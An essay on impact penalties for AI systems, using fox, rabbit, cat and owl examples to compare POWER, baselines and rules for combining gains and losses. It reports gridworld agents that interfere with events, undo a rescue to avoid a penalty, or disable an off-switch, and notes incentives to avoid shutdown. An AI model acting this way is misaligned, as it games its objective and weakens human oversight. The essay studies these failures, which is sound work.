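Suppose a rabbit hides in one of two burrows and a fox guesses which. The fox gets 1 if it guesses right and the rabbit gets 1 otherwise, so $c = 1$. Each animal has only one goal, so we don't need to average over goals. If the rabbit goes left with probability $p$ and the fox guesses left with probability $q$, the fox's POWER is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and the rabbit's is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$.

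| Rabbit | Fox | Fox's POWER | Rabbit's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half the time | Guesses left half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Left 70% of the time | Guesses left half the time | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Always left | Always guesses right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always left | Always guesses left | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row the rabbit escapes every evening, but the fox could catch it every evening by switching. Each animal has the power to win, although they can't both win. Stavrianos's example is two beginners at chess, either of whom could easily beat the other by playing well. In the last row the fox catches the rabbit every time, and the total is still 2.

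A penalty on the total would therefore respond to the wrong things. Suppose both animals choose at random, and the system then puts out feed by the left burrow, so the rabbit always goes there. The fox's POWER rises from 0.5 to 1, while the rabbit's stays at 0.5 as long as the fox keeps guessing at random. The total rises by half because the rabbit has become easier to catch. When two animals learn to stop making mistakes, the total falls from 2 to 1, and the penalty would penalize a system that gave them the chance to learn.

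Empowerment has the same fault, but more severely. If the only outcome that counts is whether the fox catches the rabbit, the two animals' total empowerment is 2 bits when both have fixed habits and 0 bits when both choose at random.

One researcher who commented on the essay found the theorem obvious because not everyone can win such a game, so when one side plays better, the others can win less. Turner replied that he had first guessed that total POWER would stay constant however the players behaved, and that he had not believed the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it to him. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the earlier results on single agents. The critic reread the proof, saw how much depends on holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, and became somewhat more positive. The proof is four lines long and perhaps not deep, but Turner's first guess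 is an easy mistake to make, and a designer who adds up animals' options is making a similar one.

A second commenter disliked that total POWER is higher when everyone plays badly, and suggested using each player's share of the total. Turner thought this would force a constant sum onto a quantity that does not have one. Using shares would not help with the burrows anyway, because each animal's share is one half in the first row of the table and in the last, where the fox wins every time.

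Turner has since added a warning to the essay that treating reward functions as goals gives a misleading picture of how AI training works. This doesn't affect the proof, which only needs numbers that add up to a constant. For animals, finding a source for those numbers is the harder problem.

### Between full opposition and shared interest

Few pairs of animals are in complete opposition. Stavrianos suggests a spectrum with constant-sum games at one end and games with identical rewards at the other. He suspects that when rewards are identical, total POWER equals the sum of what each player could get in its best case. This requires the players to coordinate. Suppose two rabbits choose between two burrows, and each gets 1 if they choose the same one. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of only 0.5, though either would have 1 if the other cooperated. Random choice is also a Nash equilibrium,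 since neither rabbit can do better by changing alone.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, graded conflict by experiment. They put two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, in a gridworld and gave each a random reward for every combination of their positions. The human agent learned its best behaviour while the AI agent moved at random. They then froze the human agent's behaviour and let the AI agent learn its best response. Repeating this for many pairs of reward functions gave them each agent's POWER at every combination of positions.

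The grade is the correlation between the two agents' POWER across those combinations. It is +1 if the positions that are good for one agent are equally good for the other, and −1 if one agent's POWER falls in proportion as the other's rises. On a three-by-three grid, agents with identical rewards had a correlation of +1. Agents with unrelated rewards had a correlation of about −0.5, even though their goals were not opposed and they could stand on the same square. The correlation in POWER reached zero only when the rewards had a correlation of about +0.2.

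Harris and Suo then moved to a maze with 31 squares and kept the rewards unrelated. They varied whether the agents could share a square or got in each other's way, and how far ahead the agents looked. With a discount factor of 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for 1% of its value, while with 0.99 it counts for 98%.

| | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
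| Far-sighted (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made short-sighted agents slightly less opposed, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other. It made far-sighted agents more opposed. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was inside and the AI agent was near enough to shut it in. This effect appeared rather suddenly, at discount factors somewhere above 0.9. A longer horizon can therefore reduce a conflict, but it can also make it worthwhile for one agent to trap the other.

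Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. The set-up is also lopsided, because the human agent learned its behaviour while the other agent moved at random, and it can't adapt when that changes. This reasonably represents prey with fixed habits meeting a clever predator, but not two species that have long lived together.

The grade also depends on which situations it includes. In the gate example, closing the gate takes 2 bits from the fox and gives each rabbit 1, so the correlation across those two situations is −1. Suppose the system can also fill a dry pond, which gives every animal 2 more bits. With the pond full, the fox has 5 bits when the gate is open and 3 when it is closed, while a rabbit has 3 and 4. Over all four situations, the correlation is about +0.3. Closing the gate still takes as much from the fox and gives as much to each rabbit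 as before, but the system can now also fill the pond, which benefits them all.

### Predators and prey over several generations

Neither agent in the maze needs the other. A fox needs rabbits, and if it caught every one this year it would starve the next. To see what this does to the conflict we have to follow populations over several generations, and the usual starting point is the Lotka–Volterra equations, on which Soucy, in *Cats, Rabbits, Birds, and Viruses, Oh My!*, builds a student model of an island ecosystem. With $x$ prey and $y$ predators,

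$$\frac{dx}{dt} = gx - hxy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = exy - my$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of the rabbits, $h$ is the predation rate, $m$ is the death rate of the foxes and $e$ is the rate at which eating rabbits produces new foxes. Suppose $g = 1$, $h = 0.1$, $m = 0.5$ and $e = 0.01$, with time in years. The number of foxes is steady when their births match their deaths, so $ex = m$ and there are $0.5/0.01 = 50$ rabbits. The number of rabbits is steady when their growth matches their losses to foxes, so $g = hy$ and there are $1/0.1 = 10$ foxes.

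The number of rabbits depends only on facts about foxes, and the number of foxes only on facts about rabbits and how easily foxes catch them. Suppose the system grows better grass and raises the rabbits' growth rate to 1.2. The new equilibrium has 12 foxes and still 50 rabbits, and each rabbit's yearly rate of death by fox, $hy$, rises from 1 to 1.2. Tracking the rabbits for a week after the grass improved would show a gain for them, but over generations only the foxes become more numerous.

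Suppose instead that the system raises the foxes' death rate to 0.6. There are then 60 rabbits and still 10 foxes. Each fox eats 6 rabbits a year instead of 5, but lives on average 20 months instead of 24. A penalty based on fox numbers would record no change.

A single cull has even less lasting effect in this model. If the system removes half the foxes once, both populations start to cycle, with the foxes rising and falling later than the rabbits. Dividing the first equation by $x$ gives $g - hy$ as the growth rate per rabbit. Over a full cycle the number of rabbits returns to its starting value, so this rate averages zero, and the average number of foxes must be $g/h = 10$, as before. By the same reasoning, the average number of rabbits is 50. Whether the cull looks like a loss for foxes or for rabbits depends on when in the cycle the system measures.

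These results come from a very simple model. Every fox hunts in proportion to the number of rabbits and never gets full, it eats nothing else, and neither species learns, hides or has a breeding season. If the foxes disappear, the rabbits multiply without limit. Soucy fixes this last problem with a cap $K$ on the number of rabbits the land can support, replacing $gx$ with $gx(1 - x/K)$. The equilibrium becomes

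$$x = \frac{m}{e}, \qquad y = \frac{g}{h}\left(1 - \frac{m}{eK}\right)$$

| | No cap | Cap of 100 rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50 rabbits, 10 foxes | 50 rabbits, 5 foxes |
| Rabbits' growth rate raised to 1.2 | 50 rabbits, 12 foxes | 50 rabbits, 6 foxes |
| Foxes' death rate raised to 0.6 | 60 rabbits, 10 foxes | 60 rabbits, 4 foxes |

With a cap, the populations settle after a disturbance instead of cycling forever, and raising the foxes' death rate does reduce their number. Better grass still increases the number of foxes but not the number of rabbits. Foxes can survive only if the land can feed more than $m/e = 50$ rabbits.

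This last condition shows why the relation is not constant-sum over generations. If heavy mowing lowers the cap from 100 to 40, the estate goes from 50 rabbits and 5 foxes to 40 rabbits and no foxes. Both species lose, which can't happen when one side's loss is always the other's gain. But only the foxes depend on the other species. At the original cap, there would be 100 rabbits without foxes, so in these equations rabbits don't benefit from having foxes around, even in the long run.

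### Competition and mutualism

Two species can also be in conflict because they eat the same grass, even though neither eats the other. In a model of rabbits and hares that share a meadow, each hare uses up $\theta$ of a rabbit's place under the cap, and each rabbit uses up $\theta$ of a hare's. Each species then settles at $K$ minus $\theta$ times the number of the other. A negative $\theta$ describes mutualism, in which each species helps the other, as jackdaws and deer may do when the birds pick ticks off the deer. The table uses a cap of 100 for each species in the competition and mutualism rows, and the capped fox model in the predation rows.

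| Relation | Numbers at the start | After removing one species |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for exactly the same food ($\theta = 1$) | 50 rabbits, 50 hares | 100 rabbits |
| Competition for some of the same food ($\theta = 0.5$) | 67 rabbits, 67 hares | 100 rabbits |
| Predation, removing the predator | 50 rabbits, 5 foxes | 100 rabbits |
| Predation, removing the prey | 50 rabbits, 5 foxes | no foxes |
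| Mutualism ($\theta = -0.2$) | 125 deer, 125 jackdaws | 100 deer |

When the two competitors need exactly the same food, their numbers add up to 100, so each hare removed makes room for one more rabbit. (The model allows any split; the table shows an even one.) Of these relations, this is the closest to a constant-sum game, and a longer horizon does not make it less so. When their food needs overlap only partly, removing 67 hares makes room for only 33 more rabbits, so the rabbits gain less than the hares lose.

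An option-based penalty handles mutualism most easily, because removing either species harms both and there is no gain to weigh against the loss. Competition requires a choice between the species, but whether a change helps or harms each one stays the same over time. Predation is harder, because a change that helps the prey this season may mainly help the predator a few years later, so the system has to decide how far ahead to look before it can tell which animal has lost.

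### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

These effects occurred on Macquarie Island, about halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, people brought cats there in about 1820 and rabbits in 1878, and by 1960 the rabbits were badly damaging the native plants. In 1978 managers released the Myxoma virus, which kills rabbits. With fewer rabbits to eat, the cats turned to native seabirds. The managers began to eradicate the cats in 1985 and killed the last one in 2000, and rabbit numbers then rose rapidly.

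The best figures come from Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*. They corrected monthly counts at fixed sites using a thermal camera, which found more than twice as many rabbits as observers with binoculars did. They estimated that the island had about 355,000 rabbits in 1977, fewer than 30,000 through the 1980s and early 1990s, and about 222,000 at a second peak in 2005. Numbers then fell again without any new control measure, probably because the rabbits had eaten so much of the vegetation. Poison bait, a second virus and hunters removed the last of them in 2011.

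Rabbits increased after the predator disappeared, as in the capped model, but the island differed from the model in two other ways. In the model, a disease that slows the prey's growth reduces the number of predators but not the number of prey. On the island, the virus kept rabbits below a tenth of their earlier peak for almost 20 years, probably partly because the predators also ate seabirds. A predator with a second food source does not decline in step with its main prey. The cap also changed on the island, because the rabbits ate the plants that set it.

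Soucy describes the seabirds' position as a delicate balance in which cats ate the birds when there were too few rabbits, and rabbits destroyed the birds' nesting sites when there were too few cats. Whether another thousand rabbits is good or bad for a petrel therefore depends on how many cats there are. A correlation between two species' options would not, on its own, capture this dependence.

Researchers still disagree about how much removing the cats contributed to the increase in rabbits. Bergstrom and colleagues first argued in 2009 that the removal was the cause. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that supplies of the virus had become unreliable from 1999, just as the last cats were dying. They suggested that the increase came from some combination of fewer releases of the virus, plentiful food after 20 years of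 regrowth, the absence of cats, and the climate. They also pointed out that rabbits had established themselves when the island was already full of cats, and had reached very high numbers alongside them before 1978.

Bergstrom and colleagues had estimated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, which was most or all of the island's rabbits. Dowding and colleagues answered that 2,000 adult females, at 19.3 kittens each, would produce almost 40,000 young a year, far more than the cats could eat. But Soucy cites a figure of up to 90% for deaths among wild rabbits in their first year. At that rate, about 4,000 of the young would survive, and the cats could have eaten that many.

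In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues answered with new models for 1991 to 2006 that included the number of rabbits managers had infected each year by shooting them with virus-soaked pellets. They attributed about 20,000 extra rabbits to the removal of the cats using one set of population estimates, and about 40,000 using another. Both sets predate the thermal-camera correction, so the true numbers would be higher. The effect of the virus was small with the first set and not statistically significant with the second. They argued that in the early years the cats had plenty of seabirds to eat and so put less pressure on rabbits.

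The coefficient described as "small" is the effect of a single pellet hit. In the first model, each hit lowers the logarithm of rabbit numbers by 0.00034, while the absence of cats raises it by 0.165. About 500 hits a year would therefore cancel the effect of removing the cats, and the scale on Bergstrom and colleagues' chart of annual hits runs to 1,600. The cats also disappeared only once, so anything else that changed around 2000 could show up in the models as an effect of their absence. It seems likely that both the cats and the virus mattered, but the data aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, a later study of the island's albatrosses, attributes the increase to the same four causes that Dowding and colleagues proposed.

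An impact penalty for removing the cats would have varied with the year in which it was measured. In 2000 the cats had lost and some seabirds were already gaining. That May, observers confirmed that grey petrels were breeding on the island after an absence of more than 80 years. By 2005 the rabbits had gained most, and a few years later they were running short of food on badly damaged slopes. How much of this belongs in the penalty also depends on the dispute. If the rabbits would have multiplied anyway once the virus ran out, a baseline of doing nothing would have to include that part of the change.

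## Choosing the baseline for predation and introduced species

The penalty for removing the cats from Macquarie Island depends on the baseline, which is the state the designer compares the island with afterwards. Researchers mostly choose between three baselines. The starting-state baseline, $s_0$, is the world as it was when the designer switched the system on. The inaction baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now if the system had skipped only its latest action. The superscript gives the time from which the system does nothing.

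Suppose the gate has been open since the start, and the fox is now a few metres from one of the rabbits. The rabbit began with 1 bit of options and will have 0 if the fox catches it, which will happen unless something disturbs the fox. The system can frighten the fox away by sounding the mower's horn. For simplicity, the fox has 3 bits either way, although missing a meal might reduce its options over a whole winter.

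| What the system does | Rabbit | Starting state, losses only | Inaction, losses only | Inaction, gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sounds the horn | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the system for letting the fox hunt. The inaction baseline doesn't penalize it for standing by, but does penalize it for saving the rabbit if gains count as well as losses. The stepwise baseline gives the same penalties as the inaction baseline here, because sounding the horn is the system's first action. The two baselines differ only once the system has changed something.

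### Interference

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) call the horn-sounding behaviour interference, and they built a gridworld to test for it. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish, because once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The penalty caused this interference, since an agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time.

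The same thing happened in two other sets of experiments. When Turner and colleagues gave AUP a starting-state baseline, their agent blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. The agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline, and in none when the baseline was doing nothing. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with it.

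The 2020 paper also defines an incentive to interfere in a way that a designer can use as a test. The incentive exists if some plan scores better than the baseline policy (the default course of action, such as doing nothing) when the task reward is removed and only the reward or penalty for side effects is left. On the estate, the penalty fails this test if the system still has a reason to leave its shed and chase the fox when it is no longer rewarded for hay.

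Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use the starting state as the baseline in the version of their formula that caps the credit for improvements. Applied to rabbits, this version would give the system a reason to protect every rabbit from every fox. Some people would welcome that, but the system would also have a reason to protect frogs from herons and keep dying trees alive.

### Undoing a rescue

The inaction baseline avoids interference, since the fox would have caught the rabbit without the system too. But it creates a problem that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The baseline is a world where the agent does nothing and the vase soon breaks, so an agent that rescues the vase continually incurs a penalty because it is intact. Many of the agents put the vase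 back on the belt after collecting the points.

The gate example shows how this could happen with animals. The gate is open at the start, and the landowner gives the system a one-time reward of 5 units for shutting the fox out of the meadow. Closing the gate reduces the fox's options by 2 bits. With $\beta = 0.5$ and only losses counting, the penalty is 1 unit for every minute the gate stays closed. Keeping it closed for 20 minutes would leave the system with 5 − 20 = −15, so it closes the gate, collects the reward and lets the fox back in after one minute, which leaves it with 5 − 1 = 4.

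The 2018 experiments compared every pairing of baseline and deviation measure. The deviation measures included relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, a cruder measure based only on the ability to return to the baseline.

| Test | Unwanted behaviour | Combinations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Starting state with relative reachability or attainable utility |
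| Vase | Puts the rescued vase back | Inaction with discounted unreachability, with discounted relative reachability, and with any measure that counts gains |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner for good | Unreachability with every baseline |
| Off-switch | Disables the switch | Inaction with relative reachability or attainable utility, counting losses only |

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths for each combination and kept the best, so poor tuning probably does not explain the failures. They did not run the stepwise baseline on the off-switch test, and in the other three tests it failed only when paired with unreachability.

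In the vase test, an agent penalized by undiscounted relative reachability, counting only losses, did not put the vase back on the belt. Taking the vase off is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset by putting it back. This result is less helpful for animals. Closing the gate is also reversible, but a penalty on the fox's own options still applies. When animals are in conflict, a rescue usually makes one of them lose something, so counting only losses does not remove the incentive to undo the rescue.

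### Comparing one step at a time

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both faults. If the fox is about to catch a rabbit, it will do so whether or not the system skips its next action, so the system receives no penalty for standing by. Once the system has closed the gate, the next comparison starts with the gate closed. The system is therefore penalized for the fox's loss only once, when it causes the loss, and gains nothing by reopening the gate.

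In Turner and colleagues' comparison, AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all five tests. The starting-state version failed the pallet test, and the inaction version put the vase back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for much the same reasons.

The drawback is that the system also has no reason to prevent harm it has just set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door.

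The incentive can be worse on the estate. Suppose the gate starts closed, and the system opens it to bring in the mower. The three rabbits lose 1 bit each, so the deviation is 3. Once the mower is through, an open gate is the default, and closing it would take 2 bits from the fox. The system's total is 3 if it leaves the gate open and 5 if it closes it. The ordinary inaction baseline always uses a closed gate for comparison, so each further minute with the gate open adds 3 and closing it adds nothing.

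Flo, summarising a 2020 post by Krakovna for the *Alignment Newsletter*, describes this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the system earns it for as long as the task stays done. The landowner would reward the system for every minute the fox is out of the meadow, so the system would lose reward by reopening the gate.

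*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three objections to this. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the system ignore harm done while the task stays complete. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. A system rewarded for every minute the task stays complete also has a reason to avoid being switched off. The paper concludes that offsetting is still unsolved and needs a new baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the system compares a whole plan with doing nothing over a limited period. It would then have a reason to shut the gate behind the mower but none to reverse what it did years ago.

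All the inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. A self-driving car on a bend crashes if it does nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that the car would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee inside it, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if the estate's pond stays full only because the system runs a pump, doing nothing kills the frogs, so a system that poisoned them slowly might receive only a small penalty under the stepwise baseline.

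### Hunts that might fail

A fox doesn't catch every rabbit it chases, so the baseline also has to account for chance. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent not to interfere with the person in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the others. This requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened on that occasion.

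If a fox succeeds 30% of the time, an average baseline would give the rabbit 0.7 bits. On an evening when the fox catches the rabbit, the rabbit has 0 bits, so the system is penalized for a 0.7-bit loss it didn't cause and has a reason to interfere. If the fox would have missed, the rabbit has 1 bit, and the system could remove 0.3 bits without penalty.

Outside a simulation, it is hardly possible to know what the fox would have done on one evening, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. Using that knowledge would also cause problems, because one pass of the mower can change which rabbit the fox happens to meet. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* recommends comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. This works for the fox if both sides of the comparison are forecasts made at the same moment. The penalty for doing nothing is then always zero, and mowing is penalized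 only if it changes the rabbits' chances of survival.

### Effects that arrive seasons later

A comparison made one step at a time misses harm that takes longer than a step to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes it breaking. The same would happen if the system cleared a hedge in summer and the rabbits had nowhere to hide the following winter. The rabbits would not yet have lost anything in summer, and the baseline would no longer include the hedge by winter.

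The remedy is to simulate both courses of events forward. Starting from the moment after the action, the system predicts what would happen if it did nothing more, and compares this with a prediction in which it never took the action. Researchers call these predictions inaction rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper averages over the whole rollout, with later steps discounted. With an animal's options in place of their value function, the formula is

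$$\bar{O}_i(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, O_i\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\right)$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state $k$ steps later if the system does nothing from time $t$ on. If clearing the hedge costs a rabbit 1 bit permanently, starting $K$ days later, the sum works out to a loss of $\gamma^K$.

For a loss that starts after 180 days, this is 0.49 bits with a daily discount factor of 0.996, 0.16 bits with 0.99, and practically nothing with 0.9. The designer would need a factor of about 0.9998 to give a loss ten years away half the weight of an immediate one. Most effects on populations take years, so an ordinary-looking discount factor can remove them almost entirely from the penalty.

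Turner and colleagues instead compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, nine steps ahead in their experiments. This is easier to compute but leaves out anything that happens afterwards. They found that the number of steps made no difference as long as it covered the relevant interaction. That interaction takes a few steps in a gridworld but may take several generations between foxes and rabbits, and a single comparison date could fall at any point in their population cycle.

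The rollout also assumes that the system never acts again. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* compares this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. A system that drains a pond to mend a sluice, and plans to refill it next week, would be penalized as if the pond would stay dry. The paper suggests simulating the system's actual plan instead. Both approaches require a good model of the ecosystem. The gridworld agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, but nobody has one for Macquarie Island, even after decades of animal counts.

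### Introduced species

An introduced species is one that humans brought to a place, and it is called invasive when it spreads and harms species already there. Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline rests on an assumption about what is already in good order. For the starting state, this is the present arrangement of the world. For inaction, it is the processes already under way, and for stepwise inaction, it is those processes as they keep adjusting to what the system does. When an invasive species is spreading, one of the processes already under way is harmful.

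In this example, a wood has native red squirrels and introduced grey squirrels, which compete for the same food. The figures are invented and give each species' total options in bits. A century ago the reds had 20 and there were no greys. Today the reds have 12 and the greys have 10. The system can leave both species alone, hold both at today's level by trapping some greys each year, or remove the greys. The last three columns give the deviation ten years from now, counting only losses.

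| What the system does | Reds in ten years | Greys in ten years | Starting state | Inaction | A century ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Holds both at today's level | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Removes the greys | 18 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 |

The best action differs with each baseline. With today as the baseline, it is to freeze the invasion halfway. With inaction as the baseline, the greys' spread is the default, so removing them carries a penalty of 20, including 10 bits they don't have yet. The reds' decline adds no penalty because it would happen anyway. The historical baseline reverses this, and the system then receives a penalty of 16 for doing nothing.

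Using inaction as the baseline also brings back the offsetting problem. If the landowner rewards the system once for removing the greys, the ordinary inaction baseline keeps penalizing it for their absence, which gives it a reason to let some back in. The stepwise baseline penalizes the removal only once. But if greys arrive from the next valley, their return is the new default, and the system receives another penalty for every later removal.

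A historical baseline needs a date and a reason for choosing it. Macquarie Island had no cats or rabbits in 1800, and cats but no rabbits in 1850, so eradicating the cats would count as a loss only against the 1850 baseline. The date might be chosen because it is the last time before people interfered, because it marks the earliest state that is still recoverable, or because the law specifies it. These criteria can give quite different years.

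A historical baseline is a starting-state baseline with an earlier start, so it also gives the system a reason to reverse everything that has changed since the chosen date, including changes that no human caused. Naiff and Goel warn that undoing old changes can cause severe harm, because others have since made decisions that depend on those changes. They are writing about people and other agents, but the point also applies to a buzzard that has come to rely on grey squirrels for food.

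Krakovna would probably object to using the baseline this way. When a reader of her post asked whether a baseline should reflect how good or bad the default is, she replied that it shows what happens by default and is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes baselines in this literature as reference points for measuring impact, not standards for judging performance. A baseline set a century ago is such a standard because it reflects a view about which animals ought to be there.

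It seems better to put that view in the task reward, where people can see it and argue about it. The landowner would decide that the greys should be removed and set a reward for doing so, and the penalty would still include what the greys lose. In the table, removing them makes sense only if the reward exceeds $20\beta$. Whether the greys' options should count for less because humans introduced them is a question about the weights, not the baseline.

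### Barred owls and spotted owls

The United States has a dispute of this kind over two owls that compete for the same forests. The northern spotted owl lives in old forest near the Pacific coast, and the federal government has listed it as threatened since 1990. The barred owl comes from eastern North America and spread west during the twentieth century. It is larger, eats a wider range of prey and drives spotted owls off their territories.

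In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. That averages 15,000 a year, which the agency estimates is less than half a percent of North America's barred owls.

The main evidence for the plan is a field experiment that Wiens and colleagues published in 2021. They removed barred owls from some areas and left them in comparable ones. Spotted owls declined by 0.2% a year with removal and by 12.1% a year without it. At those rates, 100 spotted owls would fall to 98 after ten years with removal and to 28 without it. A system with an inaction baseline would be penalized for every barred owl it shot, but not for the 72 spotted owls lost if it did nothing.

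A baseline of 1900 would favour shooting the barred owls, but the reason for choosing that date is part of the dispute. The agency treats barred owls as invasive in the west. Settlers planted trees and suppressed fires on the Great Plains, which probably helped the owls cross. Opponents reply that nobody carried the birds west, and that a native North American species has simply extended its range. If "introduced" means humans brought the animal, the barred owl is a borderline case.

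Animal welfare groups, led by Animal Wellness Action and the Center for a Humane Economy, also argue that the plan can't work. They say new barred owls will move into the emptied territories, so the shooting would never end, and that shooters may kill spotted owls by mistake. The groups put the cost at about $1.35 billion, and opponents have challenged the plan in federal court. If new owls do replace the ones shot each year, a system with a stepwise baseline would be penalized again every year for shooting the replacements.

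In October 2025 the US Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution that would have overturned the plan. Timber companies supported the plan because they feared that cancelling it would delay logging. The plan permits the killing but does not require any agency or landowner to do it, so the number of owls shot could stay well below the maximum.

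## Rules for combining gains and losses

Once the designer has chosen a baseline, the system can calculate how many bits each animal has gained or lost. Let $O_i$ be animal $i$'s options and $\Delta_i$ the change in them. Closing the gate gives $\Delta = -2$ for the fox and $+1$ for each of the three rabbits. A combining rule turns these four numbers into one, and whether closing the gate counts as harmful depends on which of the common rules the designer uses.

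| Rule | Formula | Closing an open gate | Opening a closed gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | $\sum_i \lvert\Delta_i\rvert$ | 5 | 5 |
| Decrease-only penalty | $\sum_i \max(-\Delta_i, 0)$ | 2 | 3 |
| Signed sum | $\sum_i \Delta_i$ | +1 | −1 |
| Worst-off | $\min_i O_i$ | stays at 1 | stays at 1 |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule, $\xi = 1$ | $-\log_2 \sum_i 2^{-\xi O_i}$ | rises from −0.70 to −0.32 | falls from −0.32 to −0.70 |

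The first two rows are penalties, so a larger number is worse. In the other three, a larger number is better, so a designer would penalize a decrease.

### Counting every change, or only losses

AUP penalizes absolute change to deter the system from avoiding shutdown, but a rabbit's gains don't raise that concern. If the system filled the dry pond and gave each of the four animals 2 more bits, the penalty would be 8, more than for shutting out the fox. Counting gains is still defensible because a gain for one species often precedes a loss for another, as when better grass for rabbits leads to more foxes. But the rule then deters helping the animals as strongly as harming them, which suits a nature reserve better than a farm.

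Under the decrease-only penalty with $\beta = 0.5$, the system needs a task reward above 1 to close the gate and above 1.5 to open it. Otherwise it leaves the gate as it is. The rule therefore favours the existing state, even if the designer's baseline is a gate that somebody left shut by accident.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, the variant of their formula that caps the credit for improvements. The agent's extra reward for ending in state $s'$ is proportional to

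$$\sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\left(V(s'), V(s_0)\right)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and each $V$ is a value function, which gives the reward somebody can expect from a state. In their test, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others, who enter from different points and lose 1 point for every step. When gains counted in full, the agent moved the doll closer to most of the others. With the cap, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made the walk longer for one of them.

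They remark that an agent under this rule might still do harm and then just enough good to counterbalance it. This depends on what each $V$ describes. Suppose every animal has its own value function, equal to its bits, and the gate starts open. After the gate closes, the capped values are 1 for the fox and 1 for each rabbit. Their sum is 4, down from 6 at the start, and no gain to the rabbits can raise it. But the paper also allows a single $V$ to pool several agents. If one value function adds up the bits of all four animals, it rises from 6 to 7, the cap brings it back to 6, and the total no longer reflects the fox's loss.

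A system could also counterbalance effects within one animal, for example by digging up a rabbit's burrow and planting clover so that the rabbit's total stays the same. Because the rule applies only to the final state, a system could also shut the fox out all winter and avoid a penalty by letting it back in on the last day. To prevent all this, a designer would have to keep a separate value function for each animal, and perhaps for each of its needs, and evaluate these functions at more than one point in time.

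### Letting gains pay for losses

The signed sum gives +1 for closing the gate. With two rabbits it would give 0, and with one rabbit −1, so the result depends on how many animals gain. The rule's flaw is that enough small gains can offset any loss. Twelve rabbits that each gain a quarter of a bit exactly offset a fox that loses all 3 of its bits.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' basic version is a sum of this kind, weighted by probability and by a caring coefficient. They tested it in Craft-World, a gridworld where two agents each have to make a box. Both need a hammer, some wood and the only key to the factory. The second agent's behavior is fixed. The first agent learns, giving its own reward a weight of 1 and the second agent's a weight of $\alpha_2$. Agents lose points for each step, and an agent that can never get the key loses 100.

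| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

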